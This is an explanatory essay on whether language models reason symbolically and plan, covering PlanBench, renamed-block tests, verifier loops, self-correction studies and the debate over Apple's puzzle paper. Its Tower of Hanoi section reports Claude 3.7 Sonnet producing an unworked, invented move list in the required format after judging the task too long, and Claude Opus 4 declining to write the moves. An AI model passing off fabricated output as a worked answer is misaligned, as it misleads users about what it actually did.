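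In October 2026, Yale publicised a study of how language models might represent symbols anyway. Tom McCoy compares the effect to a pointillist painting, whose dots form a pattern only when the viewer steps back (*Yale-Led Study Offers Clues on How AI Chatbots 'Reason' Like Humans*, Newsroom America, 2026). The study is very probably *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, August 2026).

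The paper starts from the problem of word order. Suppose a network represents "cats" by the number 2 and "dogs" by 5. If it simply adds them, "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" both come to 7. It can keep them apart by multiplying each word by a code for its position, such as (1, 0) for the subject and (0, 1) for the object. Then "cats chase dogs" becomes (2, 0) + (0, 5) = (2, 5), and "dogs chase cats" becomes (5, 2). The general formula is

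*W*(Σ *f*ᵢ ⊗ *r*ᵢ) + *b*

where each *f* is the vector for a word or number, each *r* is the vector for its position, and ⊗ multiplies every entry of one by every entry of the other. *W* and *b* then stretch, rotate and shift the result. After that, no single entry need stand for any one word, so the structure is invisible to someone who reads the entries one by one.

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to the internal vectors of several kinds of network, including seven large language models. Their most demanding test used GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, on six tasks in arithmetic, logic, Python code and sentence rewriting. In every layer, the researchers replaced the model's own vectors for each problem with vectors calculated from the formula. Average accuracy did not fall by more than 2.4 percentage points on any task.

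The researchers also edited parts of the structure. Given −2 + 3 × −4, the model should answer −14. They subtracted the formula's vector for "3 in this position" and added the one for "8 in this position", which should change the answer to −34. Edits of this type worked 97.8% of the time. Across 31 types of edit, including moving an adjective from one noun to another, the average success rate was 90.3%. The model therefore uses this structure to produce its answers.

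A network could store "cats as subject" and "cats as object" as two unrelated items. To test this, the researchers fitted the formula without some word-position pairs, then checked its predictions for those pairs. For GPT-OSS, the predictions were well above chance on every task except arithmetic. The exception may be related to the rules of thumb that other researchers have found in models' arithmetic, but the study doesn't establish this.

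McCoy and colleagues conclude that networks are almost but not quite symbol systems, a position called limitivism. Their most direct evidence comes from a separate network trained to reconstruct a sentence from the vector at its full stop. It exactly reconstructed 71% of complex sentences from GPT-OSS's own middle-layer vectors and 96% from the formula's cleaner versions, although it had never trained on the cleaner ones. The real vectors must therefore have contained the structure, mixed with noise or other information.

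On this view, training on statistics can produce approximate rules, so rules and statistics are not alternatives. Such a network might well make the occasional mistakes seen in the cipher tasks. But the formula describes how the network stores information, not how it calculates with it, and the researchers had to choose the possible positions themselves. GPT-OSS was also already good at most of the tasks.

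McCoy and colleagues also ask why networks that combine words and positions so systematically often fail on new combinations. In earlier work, networks trained on sentences with "hedgehog" only as the subject often made mistakes when it was the object. The team suggests that training may produce orderly vectors only for the combinations it covers. They compare this to word2vec, an older program that learned one vector for each word. Its vectors roughly obeyed the sum king − man + woman = queen, but if "queen" had been missing from its training text, it would not have learned a suitable vector for that word. Similarly, a model could have well-organised representations for base 10 and poor ones for base 9. The study included neither ciphers nor unfamiliar bases, so this explanation remains untested for the failures described here.

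## Planning with stacked blocks

A solver can decode a shift cipher by repeating one step for every letter, but in planning it also has to choose which step comes next. In classical planning, the simplest form of the problem, the solver knows everything about the starting situation and the result of every action is certain.

Suppose that a blue block stands on an orange one, and a red block stands beside them on the table. The goal is a tower with orange on blue and blue on red. A list of facts, such as "blue is on orange" and "red is clear" (nothing is on top of it), describes the state. One hand can pick up a block from the table, put it down there, stack it on another block or unstack it. Each action has preconditions, which must be true beforehand, and effects, which are the facts it changes. Picking up the orange block, for instance, requires an empty hand and an orange block that is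 clear and on the table. A plan is a sequence of actions that reaches the goal:

1. Unstack blue from orange.
2. Stack blue on red.
3. Pick up orange.
4. Stack orange on blue.

The two parts of the goal interact. A solver who put blue on the table and then orange on blue would achieve half the goal but would have to undo it to get blue onto red. The number of possible arrangements also grows quickly, from 13 with three blocks to 501 with five and nearly 59 million with ten.

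### PlanBench and its renamed blocks

*PlanBench*, by Valmeekam, Olmo, Kambhampati and colleagues (2022), turned such problems into a test for language models. Its main set has 600 problems with three to five blocks. Each prompt gives the rules in full, and a program checks the plan, so any valid plan counts as correct.

GPT-4 solved 34.3% of the problems after seeing one solved example. When given a list of actions and asked only to predict the resulting state, it was right 31.8% of the time. That task involves no choice of actions, so much of GPT-4's trouble must have been in keeping track of the blocks. People did better at planning. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) gave 50 people one problem each, and 39 found a valid plan.

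The group also wrote a version called Mystery Blocksworld, which changes the names and keeps the logic:

| Plain blocks | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|
| Pick up / put down | Attack / succumb |
| Stack / unstack | Overcome / feast |
| The block is clear | Province |
| The block is on the table | Planet |
| The hand is empty | Harmony |
| The hand is holding the block | Pain |
| One block is on another | One object craves another |

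The plan above becomes "feast blue from orange, overcome blue from red, attack orange, overcome orange from blue." Another version uses random strings of letters and digits. Drew McDermott introduced this kind of renaming at a planning competition in 1998 to check that planning programs worked in any domain, and it makes no difference to those programs.

Without a solved example, GPT-4 solved 210 of the 600 plain problems, but only one of the Mystery problems and none with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues argue that reasoning should still work when the names change, so GPT-4's successes were probably pattern matching. The scores show that GPT-4 relied on what the words mean. They are weaker evidence that it recalled whole plans, because it could also have kept track of the state using its knowledge of real blocks, such as the fact that you can't lift a block from the bottom of a tower.

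### Would the new names confuse people too?

The online essay *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* argues in a footnote that the renaming produces unnatural English, since "pain object" is not a normal way to state a fact and one object does not normally "feast" another. It also says a person would find the random strings nearly incomprehensible. The 50 people in the 2023 study saw only plain blocks, so there is no human score on the renamed problems to compare with GPT-4's.

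In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024), the critics responded by putting a full translation into the prompt, explaining, for example, that "harmony" means an empty hand. They also suggested that the model think in terms of blocks and translate back at the end. Language models translate well, so a model that could combine translating with planning should have scored nearly as well as it did on plain blocks, but GPT-4 reached only 10%.

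This is a good reply in GPT-4's case, because strange English alone can't explain a failure that a glossary doesn't fix. But GPT-4 solved only about 35% of the plain problems, and a mistake in translating either way would spoil an otherwise correct plan. The test therefore shows that GPT-4 was bad at combining translation with planning, which is a narrower claim than saying that it could only recall plans.

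### The first reasoning model

The same paper tested o1-preview within about a week of its release in September 2024. The model solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of the Mystery problems and 37.3% of a new set with random strings. The best earlier model on the plain problems, Llama 3.1 405B, had solved 62.6%, and no earlier model had reached 5% on the Mystery problems.

On 110 longer plain problems, with 6 to 20 blocks and shortest plans of 20 to 40 steps, o1-preview's score fell to 23.6%. A constant error rate per step can't explain this drop. Even if every small problem had needed only two steps, the model's 97.8% success rate on them would imply 98.9% reliability per step, which is enough to complete a 40-step plan about 64% of the time. More blocks may make each step harder. Valmeekam and colleagues also suspected that OpenAI had capped the length of the model's reasoning, which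 would have lowered its scores.

They then made 100 small problems unsolvable by adding an impossible condition to the goal. The model recognised 27% of these as unsolvable, gave an empty plan for 19%, and wrote a full, necessarily wrong plan for 54%. It defended one answer by saying that block *a* was on block *c* because *a* was on *b* and *b* was on *c*. With random strings, it also declared 11.5% of solvable problems impossible.

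The critics had called earlier models approximate retrievers, but they called o1 an approximate reasoner whose gains were not yet robust. *LLM Generality is a Timeline Crux* went further and revised its forecasts. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus discusses Apple's puzzle tests, which also used stacked blocks, in the 2025 post *A Knockout Blow for LLMs?*. He quotes Kambhampati's view that reasoning models learn to approximate the unfolding of an algorithm, which is very different from even approximate retrieval.

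### Frontier models against planning programs

*Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) uses 360 newly generated problems in eight domains, because PlanBench's small problems could no longer separate the best models. The blocks problems have up to 477 blocks. Each model had one attempt and no tools, and the planning programs had 30 minutes per problem. The latest version of the paper includes models from 2026.

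| Solver | Solved, normal names | Solved, random names |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| LAMA (planning program) | 204 | 204 |
| Scorpion Maidu (2023 competition winner) | 234 | 234 |

One of GPT-5's valid plans solved an elevator problem in 1,729 steps. By then, it was no longer accurate to say that language models lack the ability to plan.

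Recall could still explain some of the success, but recognising the renamed domains can't be what kept Gemini 3.1 Pro's score up. Its written reasoning shows that it consistently recognised four of the domains under their random names, including blocks, and never recognised the other four. After the renaming, it solved seven fewer problems in each group, down from 104 in the recognised domains and 141 in the others.

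A high score on blocks is also weaker evidence of search than it looks, because the model often put every block on the table and then built the goal from the bottom up. This method always works, takes at most four actions per block and requires accurate bookkeeping over a long plan, but no search. Sokoban is a better test of looking ahead because the solver pushes boxes around a grid and can get one permanently stuck. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 15 of 45 Sokoban problems with normal names, and Scorpion Maidu solved 22. Planning programs also have a decisive advantage when the plan must be the shortest possible. They run on one processor core, typically for seconds, while the models need clusters of expensive chips.

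Many models still plan less well when the names in a problem are changed. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026), in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, renamed the facts in blocks problems a few at a time. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% when every fact was renamed. The model attempted every problem, but it produced more malformed actions and more actions whose preconditions were false. *Adversarially Attacking Symbolic Vocabulary Vulnerabilities In LLM Planners* (2026) reports steep drops in performance for two open reasoning models, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and gpt-oss-120b, especially on blocks problems.

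The same paper tried translation again with o4-mini, a reasoning model. On one renamed domain, o4-mini succeeded 60% of the time, and 98% of the time after it had translated the names back into sensible ones. GPT-4 had gained little from a glossary, which suggested that it failed to combine skills. Most of o4-mini's difficulty, at least in that domain, came from the vocabulary.

### The model proposes, a program checks

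Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024) still saw a use for language models in planning. In *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, they proposed a scaffold in which the model suggests ideas and other software checks whether they work.

Suppose the model's first plan for the three blocks begins "pick up orange". The verifier simulates the plan from the starting state and finds that the orange block can't be picked up because the blue block is on it. The software adds this error to the prompt and asks the model for another plan. The loop repeats until a plan passes or the attempts run out. The system is sound, meaning that every plan it outputs is valid, as long as the verifier's rules are right. It is not complete, because it can't find a valid plan if the model never proposes one. The model can also help write the verifier's rules, which people then correct.

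Valmeekam and colleagues had already tried this on problems that GPT-4 had failed. Within 15 rounds of feedback it solved 41 of 50 plain blocks problems, but only 5 of 50 Mystery ones. A stronger proposer gains more. Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, put o1-preview in the loop for up to ten rounds:

| Problems | o1-preview alone | With a verifier |
|---|---|---|
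| Plain blocks, 20 or more steps | 23.6% | 98.2% |
| Sokoban | 12.7% | 43.6% |
| Travel itineraries | 10% | 65% |
| Trips to ten cities | 4% | 15.5% |

Extra attempts would produce some of this gain even if the model ignored the feedback. OpenAI hid o1's reasoning, so the researchers could not tell how it used the criticism. The loop also raised the cost of the 110 blocks problems from $52 to $139.

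Stacking blocks doesn't require a loop between a language model and a verifier, since a planning program can use the verifier's rules to solve the problem itself. Fast Downward, a standard planner, solved all 600 small problems in a fraction of a second each. The loop makes more sense when someone can check a plan but nobody has a complete formal description to give a planner. *EvoPlan* (2026) includes a simple case, in which the rules use new names but the goal still uses the old ones. Fast Downward solved none of these problems, while a system in which a language model matched the two vocabularies and proposed plans for programs to check solved 98–100%.

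### Can a model check its own work?

When Kambhampati and colleagues tested GPT-4 on colouring maps and similar networks, letting it criticise its own answers lowered its score, because it rejected correct answers that it had happened to find. It judged solutions no better than it produced them. Having a model verify its own plans would take less work than using a separate verifier, and the case for it is that checking a plan is usually easier than finding one. Kambhampati and colleagues reply that this argument assumes the model is reasoning; if it retrieves answers, the difficulty of the task is irrelevant.

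Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found the same problem outside planning. They asked a model to answer a question, review its answer, and then answer again. In one condition, software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the process as soon as they matched, while in the other the model had no such help.

| Model and questions | First answer | Two reviews, stopped when correct | Two reviews, no help |
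|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school maths | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, everyday knowledge | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school maths | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, everyday knowledge | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

The middle column shows why earlier papers reported success. If the software prevents correct answers from being changed, a review can't lower the score, and on multiple-choice questions even random changes would raise it. Without that protection, GPT-3.5 changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Asking a model to find problems may itself push it to change its answer. With the gentlest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo's score on school maths fell only from 91.5% to 91.0%. Debate among several copies of GPT-3.5 did worse than a simple majority vote, scoring 83.0% against 88.2% with nine responses each.

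This does not mean that current reasoning models are generally unable to correct themselves. In *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning*, Silver, Sun and colleagues (2025) planted errors in models' chains of thought and let them continue. A range of open models recovered, including some without special training for long chains of thought. The researchers suggest that reasoning training amplifies an existing ability. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 also found plans of over 200 steps with no outside feedback. Small errors compound over a plan that long, so these models must make very few, catch them as they go, or both.

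However, Huang and colleagues tested whether models can judge a finished answer, which is a different task from noticing a slip halfway through. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025) tests the same task on plain and renamed versions of the blocks problems. Self-review may raise a model's score, but it does not guarantee that a particular plan is valid, whereas an external verifier does.

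### Search inside a small network

Scores and valid plans don't show whether a network searches. In *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer*, Brinkmann, Sheshadri and colleagues (2024) looked for a search procedure in a network small enough to analyze in detail. It had six layers and 1.2 million parameters, and they trained it on 150,000 trees, each with 16 numbered nodes. The prompt lists the tree's connections in random order, then a goal and the root. The network must write the path from root to goal, and it did this correctly for 99.7% of new trees.

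Starting from the root, a solver has to guess which branch leads to the goal. Starting from the goal, there is nothing to guess, because every node has only one parent. The network works backwards. Say the path is 3 → 8 → 5 → 12, with 3 as the root:

- The first layer stores each connection at the position of its lower node, so the position for 12 now also holds 5. It also copies the goal, 12, to the position where the network will write its answer.
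- The second layer looks up 12 and retrieves its parent, 5.
- The third layer looks up 5 and retrieves 8, which is the next step from the root.

Each layer after the first can climb one level of the tree, so the network can climb five levels in a forward pass. For longer paths, it also climbs from nodes at other positions in the prompt and joins the pieces. If that fails, it uses a rule of thumb about which of the current node's children are dead ends.

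To test this account, the researchers replaced a layer's attention output with the output from a different tree that had the same node at the relevant level above the goal. If the layer only retrieves that node, the swap should not reduce performance. For paths of up to five steps, the network kept nearly all its performance. On longer paths, the account still held for the early layers but not for the last two.

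So ordinary training can produce a real search procedure in a transformer, which is evidence against the view that such networks can only match patterns. It is not evidence that Gemini or GPT-5 plans this way. Brinkmann and colleagues' network was trained on one kind of problem, always the same size, with every connection listed in the prompt. A blocks problem gives only the rules, so the solver has to work out which states each action leads to. A large model can also spread its search over thousands of written tokens instead of fitting it into one pass. *Multi-head Transformers Provably Learn Symbolic Multi-step Reasoning via Gradient Descent* (2025) analyses a version of the tree task in which the model writes the path from goal to root and then reverses it.

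For blocks, researchers are still asking the more basic question of whether a model keeps track of the state at all. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery In Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (2026) uses probes to look for facts about the current state inside models fine-tuned for planning, and tests whether those models can tell valid actions from invalid ones.

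## Apple's puzzle tests and the dispute over them

The most widely discussed critique of reasoning models also used stacked blocks, as one of its four puzzles. In June 2025 six Apple researchers, four of whom had also worked on GSM-Symbolic, reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025) that reasoning models' accuracy falls to zero once a puzzle passes a certain size. They suggested that current approaches may be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". Marcus wrote in *Seven replies to the viral Apple reasoning paper* that more than 150,000 people had read his essay on the paper. Critics soon replied that the models had failed for more mundane reasons, such as having too many moves to write down.

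### The puzzles

The best known of the four is the Tower of Hanoi. A stack of disks sits on one of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom, and the solver must move the stack to another peg. Only one disk may move at a time, and no disk may rest on a smaller one. To move eight disks, a solver moves the top seven to the spare peg, moves the largest to the target peg, and then moves the seven on top of it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2ⁿ − 1 moves. That is 7 for three disks, 255 for eight and 32,767 for fifteen.

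The puzzle takes patience and accurate bookkeeping but no search, because a simple rule determines each move. Every other move takes the smallest disk one peg further round in the same direction, and each move in between is the only legal one that doesn't involve the smallest disk.

| Puzzle | Task | Fewest moves | Size at which reasoning models dropped to about zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move *n* disks to another peg | 2ⁿ − 1 | 8 or 9 disks (255 or 511 moves) |
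| Checker Jumping | Swap *n* red and *n* blue checkers in a row with one empty space | (*n* + 1)² − 1 | 4 of each colour (24 moves) |
| River Crossing | Ferry *n* actors and their *n* agents across a river | 11 for three pairs | 3 pairs |
| Blocks World | Merge two stacks of blocks into one, alternating between them | Roughly proportional to the number of blocks | 30 blocks |

In River Crossing, no actor may be with another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. The boat holds two people when there are two or three pairs, and three when there are more pairs. Blocks World allows only one spare stack, so a solver can't spread all the blocks out on the table first, as Gemini often did in the planning tests.

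Shojaee and colleagues compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its thinking mode on and off, and DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model with the same underlying network. The NeurIPS 2025 version adds a pair of models from Alibaba. Each model gave 25 answers at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per answer. A program then simulated the moves in each answer. Any valid solution counted, even a needlessly long one, but a single illegal move made the whole answer wrong.

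### Three regimes

Reasoning models write far more text than ordinary ones, so the team also compared them using the same number of tokens for each, which let the ordinary models make more attempts. The ordinary models did as well or better on small puzzles, the reasoning models did better on medium ones, and both scored zero on large ones.

The third regime was bound to appear, because any solver with a limited budget fails if the puzzle keeps growing. The middle regime is more informative, and the reasoning models do better there.

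The finding that drew the most attention was that the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought near the puzzle size at which their accuracy collapsed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Up to that point, they had written more as the puzzles grew. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's o3-mini and weaker in Claude. Shojaee and colleagues took this decline as a sign of a fundamental limit on how the models' thinking scales.

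Apple's researchers also checked every complete list of moves in Claude's chains of thought. On easy puzzles, Claude often found a correct solution early and then explored wrong ones, which researchers call overthinking. On medium puzzles, it tended to find correct solutions late, after wrong ones. On hard puzzles, it found no correct solutions and often stuck with an early wrong answer.

The method somewhat exaggerates the overthinking because the team counted only the first appearance of each list in a chain. If a model finds the right answer and then checks it five times, the count includes one correct solution at the start and nothing later unless the model also tries something different. The paper includes one such chain, in which Claude solved the two-disk puzzle and then repeated its solution six times. While rechecking, Claude twice wrote that the description of the goal seemed garbled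 or ambiguous, so it may have had a reason to hesitate.

Finally, the team put a method for solving the Tower of Hanoi into the prompt. The models still failed at about the same puzzle size, even though carrying out a known method should be much easier than finding one.

### A joke that people took seriously

Within days, Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which argued that the design of the experiment caused the collapse. Claude Opus wrote most of the paper, and the first version listed the model as an author under the name "C. Opus".

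Lawsen had meant the paper as a joke. *Claude's rebuttal to Apple's recent paper went viral* (Kellogg, 2025) quotes a later post in which he wrote that he had intended "obvious satire". A researcher then told him that conferences regularly receive submissions of about that quality. The Decoder also reports that he never meant it as a genuine rebuttal.

The first version did contain errors. In it, Lawsen assumed that a model must rewrite its whole list of moves at every step, which makes the required text grow with the square of the number of moves. On that assumption, a model would run out of its 64,000 tokens at six or seven disks, close to where the models failed. Models don't work that way, and in the corrected version Lawsen drops the assumption and accepts that the collapse comes well before the token limit.

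The paper also includes the objection that models received no credit for "correctly recognizing unsolvable problems", but it gives no example of a model doing so. In the planning tests, o1-preview had usually failed to recognise such problems.

In *Five quick updates about that Apple reasoning paper*, Marcus defends Apple's paper by pointing to the origins of the reply, which he calls an "error-ridden joke", and says that AI enthusiasts were using the reply to save face. This is a fair criticism of people who cited the reply without checking it, but its objections could still be sound, and other critics had raised several of them independently.

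### Lists too long to write

One objection is that no model could have solved the largest Tower of Hanoi puzzles, however well it reasoned, because the answers exceeded the output limit. Each move takes about 10 tokens in the required format, so a 15-disk puzzle would need about 330,000 tokens, five times the budget. The revised Apple paper drops all towers of more than 12 disks.

Even a 12-disk solution may not fit within the token limit. The prompt told models to include the complete list of moves whenever they explored a solution in their thinking, and again in the answer. Each list for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens, so a model that followed the instruction would run out of tokens before finishing the second list.

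But length can't explain the failures at eight or nine disks. In the appendix "Response to Main Criticisms", Shojaee and colleagues point out that the 255 moves needed for eight disks fit easily into the token budget. They add that the first illegal move usually came early, after about 40 moves for eight disks and about 100 for ten.

Another possibility is that the models stopped working through the moves. The researcher Lawrence Chan reran the Tower of Hanoi test and read the answers. With nine or more disks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote that solving the puzzle by hand would take too many tokens and gave the correct general method. It then produced a wrong list of moves in the required format without having worked them out. Claude Opus 4 often refused to write the moves at all when Chan gave it the puzzle in the chat app.

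This is a good explanation for the drop in thinking tokens, at least in Claude, because a model that decides not to work through a thousand moves writes a shorter chain of thought. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude sometimes made its first error before move 50 with twelve disks, but made more than 100 correct moves before its first error with ten disks. They called this inconsistent reasoning, but it's what one would expect if Claude put less effort into the larger puzzle.

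The scoring could not distinguish a failed attempt from an invented list, because the team kept only answers in the requested format and a made-up list passes that filter. Chan interprets a shortened chain of reasoning as good judgment, which is too generous in one respect. If a model's reasoning concludes that a task is too long, its answer should state that and stop, instead of adding a wrong solution.

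Chan's observation does not explain the errors on smaller puzzles. He saw the refusals at nine disks or more, but accuracy was already falling at seven and eight. He also did not rerun Checker Jumping, where the models failed at 24 moves.

### Errors that add up

Compounding errors could explain part of the collapse. DeepSeek-R1 solved 18.2% of the eight-disk puzzles. If its errors were independent and equally likely at every move, this would mean that it got 99.3% of moves right. The same reliability would give a success rate of

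0.182^(511/255) ≈ 3%

at nine disks. With 25 attempts, a solver that succeeds 3% of the time will fail every time in over 40% of such tests. R1's score of zero at nine disks is therefore no evidence that its method broke down between eight disks and nine. The number of moves had doubled, and that was enough.

Shojaee and colleagues deny that this kind of accident is the main cause. A language model normally picks each token partly at random from its predicted probabilities. They removed the randomness by setting R1's "temperature" to zero, so that it always chose the most probable token. The collapse still occurred, and in the Tower of Hanoi it came one disk earlier.

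This shows that random choice of tokens is not the main problem, but errors can still accumulate because a model's most probable token can be wrong. At temperature zero the model makes the same mistake every time, so 25 attempts give little more information than one.

This also makes it seem less surprising that supplying the solution method did not improve the results. Chan argues that the models could already produce the method for solving the Tower of Hanoi, and that the difficulty was in carrying out hundreds of steps without a mistake.

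To answer this objection, Shojaee and colleagues repeated the experiment with Checker Jumping, a less familiar puzzle, and again found that giving models the method did not help. But the Tower of Hanoi method produces the right moves directly, while the Checker Jumping method tries every possible move and backs up when it reaches a dead end. A model that follows it still has to search, and may have to work through many more positions than the solution contains. The experiment therefore doesn't show that models fail when they only have to execute prescribed steps.

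### Short puzzles that models still failed

The easiest criticism to make concerned River Crossing, which has no solution with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three. The first version of the Apple paper included such cases and scored every answer to them as a failure. Shojaee and colleagues removed them in the revised version, explaining that these sizes need a boat that holds four, which changes the nature of the puzzle.

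The correction hardly affects the result, since most models had already failed at three pairs. That puzzle takes only 11 crossings, and there are at most 2⁷ = 128 ways to place six people and a boat on the two banks, many of them against the rules. Neither the token limit nor a long series of small errors can explain failure on a puzzle this small, and Claude typically made its first illegal move at the fourth crossing.

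One printed chain of thought shows how such a failure happens. With only two pairs to move, Claude rejected several legal opening moves as rule violations because it wrongly believed that an agent was absent from the bank. It then accepted a plan whose third crossing did break the rule, and declared the plan correct. The prompt's example of the answer format was a valid solution to this puzzle, so Claude could have copied it.

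Shojaee and colleagues were struck that Claude could solve the Tower of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but not a River Crossing puzzle that takes 11. They suggest this is because larger River Crossing puzzles are rare on the web. Chan doubts they are rare, because solutions for three pairs are easy to find, including on Wikipedia. A simpler explanation is that River Crossing requires search and the Tower of Hanoi doesn't.

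But Chan also found evidence that supports the models' critics. The models seemed to do much better when he used one of the puzzle's usual names, "jealous husbands" or "missionaries and cannibals", than when he described it in terms of actors and agents. Claude sometimes gave the right answer even though its chain of thought had not reached it. Both observations suggest that the models had memorized a published solution. This resembles GPT-4's success with common ciphers, and it is better evidence of dependence on familiar material than any failure on a Tower of Hanoi with many disks.

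### Writing a program instead

A person who needed the 32,767 moves for fifteen disks would write a short program. Lawsen asked several models to write one in Lua. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, o3 and Gemini 2.5 did so with very high accuracy in under 5,000 tokens, although Lawsen ran too few trials to give precise figures.

Chan generalizes from such results, asking in a passage that The Decoder quotes why anyone should judge the language model alone rather than an agent that combines it with a scaffold. Ordinary chat services already let their models run code.

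Shojaee and colleagues reply that they wanted to study reasoning, not obtain answers. They compare the objection to a student complaining about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it. They add that programs for these puzzles are common in textbooks and probably in the training data, so a model that writes one has shown little understanding. This last point is a good one, because solving fifteen disks takes no more insight than solving three once someone has the program. Lawsen's test is therefore weak evidence that the models could have worked out the method themselves.

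The team also asks how a model that can't reliably carry out steps by itself could be trusted to write complex code. Models' performance on software tasks is better evidence about this than an analogy with puzzles. By mid-2025, as Chan notes, language models could often complete software tasks that take a person an hour, although they still couldn't write out a thousand moves. Writing software depends less on long stretches of perfect execution, because a programmer can run the code, see an error and fix it.

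Marcus defends the test on other grounds, arguing that systems unable to solve the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks are not going to "solve physics". He says people also fail at tall towers, but often because they run out of memory, which should not be a problem for a machine with gigabytes of it.

The comparison needs some care, because most of a language model's memory holds its weights, which don't change while it works. The model keeps track of its work in the text it writes. Still, 64,000 tokens are enough to record the positions of eight disks after every move in compact notation, so Marcus is right that a shortage of memory doesn't excuse the failure. The implications for physics are less clear, because physicists don't need to write out hundreds of moves without a mistake, and they use computers when a calculation requires it.

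The Apple researchers did not test people. The Guardian ran Marcus's essay under a headline about "puzzles a child can do", but a child solving the Tower of Hanoi usually has a wooden toy, so they can see the current position and take back a bad move. The models had to write out the complete list of moves without a mistake.

### One move at a time

*Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (Su, Marques and colleagues, 2025) describes a test closer to playing with the physical toy. The model made one move at a time by calling a tool and saw the new position before choosing the next. The software blocked illegal moves and kept the full history in the prompt. The model no longer had to keep track of the disks or write hundreds of moves at once, and a legal but unhelpful move did not end the game.

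The models failed with fewer disks than when they wrote the whole solution at once, though they should have done better if those demands had caused the failures. They often returned to a position they had already visited and repeated what they had done there. With eight disks, they repeated an earlier sequence about 40% of the time when they returned to a position.

Su and colleagues suggest that writing the full solution is easier because the model can reproduce a familiar sequence from its training data. In the interactive game, one wrong move puts the model in a position that the standard solution never reaches. The team also found that as the towers grew, the models' choices became less like those of a perfect player and less like those of a player that picks legal moves at random, so the models were neither solving the puzzle nor exploring it evenly.

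This is the best evidence against the view that output length was the whole problem. But it has little to do with the dispute over reasoning models, because the models that played interactively were Claude 3.7 Sonnet without thinking and DeepSeek-V3.1. A reasoning model might have detected that it was looping. The study also ran each setting only once.

Su and colleagues used the mistaken formula from Lawsen's joke paper to estimate how many tokens the puzzles need, then found that the models used far fewer.

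### Nine puzzles and newer models

In April 2026, Utsho, Ameen and colleagues tested more recent models in a larger study, *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models*. They used nine kinds of puzzle, each with five or six levels of difficulty, and a program checked every answer against the rules. They recorded a "collapse" when a model gave no complete, readable answer, and a "fail" when it gave a wrong one.

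GPT-5 Pro succeeded in about 80% of cases and Gemini 3 Pro in over 70%. No model was best at everything:

| Puzzle | Results at the harder levels |
|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Only Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 4 |
| River Crossing | Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5 Pro stayed reliable throughout |
| Logic formulas (satisfiability) | GPT-5 Pro solved all six levels; most others failed from level 3 |
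| Measuring water with two jugs | Only Gemini 3 Pro solved level 4; nobody solved level 5 |
| Rubik's Cube | Only DeepSeek V3.2 solved level 6 |
| Sudoku | Only GPT-5 Pro and Kimi K2 Thinking solved even level 1 |

The River Crossing result matters most for the dispute because Apple's evidence was hardest to dismiss there. Two models released within about a year of the Apple paper solved the puzzle reliably. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Apple had also tested, was among the models in the study that failed early.

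The Sudoku result is odd because GPT-5 Pro did well on other puzzles with many interacting rules. One possible reason is that the prompt gave each grid as a single string of 81 characters and required the answer in the same form. To find the digits in one column, a model has to pick out every ninth character, whereas a person solving Sudoku can see the column.

Utsho and colleagues expected real reasoning to decline gradually as puzzles grow and pattern matching to break down abruptly. They found mostly abrupt declines and concluded that the models rely on brittle rules of thumb. But compounding errors alone can produce an abrupt decline, as their own approximation for the Tower of Hanoi shows:

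*P*(success) ≈ *p*^(2ⁿ − 1), where *p* is the chance of getting one move right.

With *p* at 99%, success falls from 53% at six disks to 28% at seven, 8% at eight and under 1% at nine.

Their definition of the collapse point has a similar weakness. They place it where accuracy changes fastest as difficulty increases:

λ* = arg max |*d* Acc(λ) / *d*λ|

Here λ is the difficulty and Acc(λ) is the success rate. Any curve that falls from high to low is steepest somewhere, so this formula gives a collapse point even for a smooth decline. To tell whether the model's method fails or its mistakes accumulate, researchers would need to compare error rates per move at different puzzle sizes, after excluding answers in which the model stopped working through the moves.

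### What the puzzles measured

The Tower of Hanoi results still show a limit in execution. Reasoning models from early 2025 could not reliably write several hundred dependent moves in one answer, even when they knew the method. This limit matters when a model has to carry out a long procedure without tools or checks, and other researchers have since addressed it by splitting the task into single moves and taking votes. The limit also rose quickly, and in the planning tests GPT-5 wrote an elevator plan longer than a ten-disk solution.

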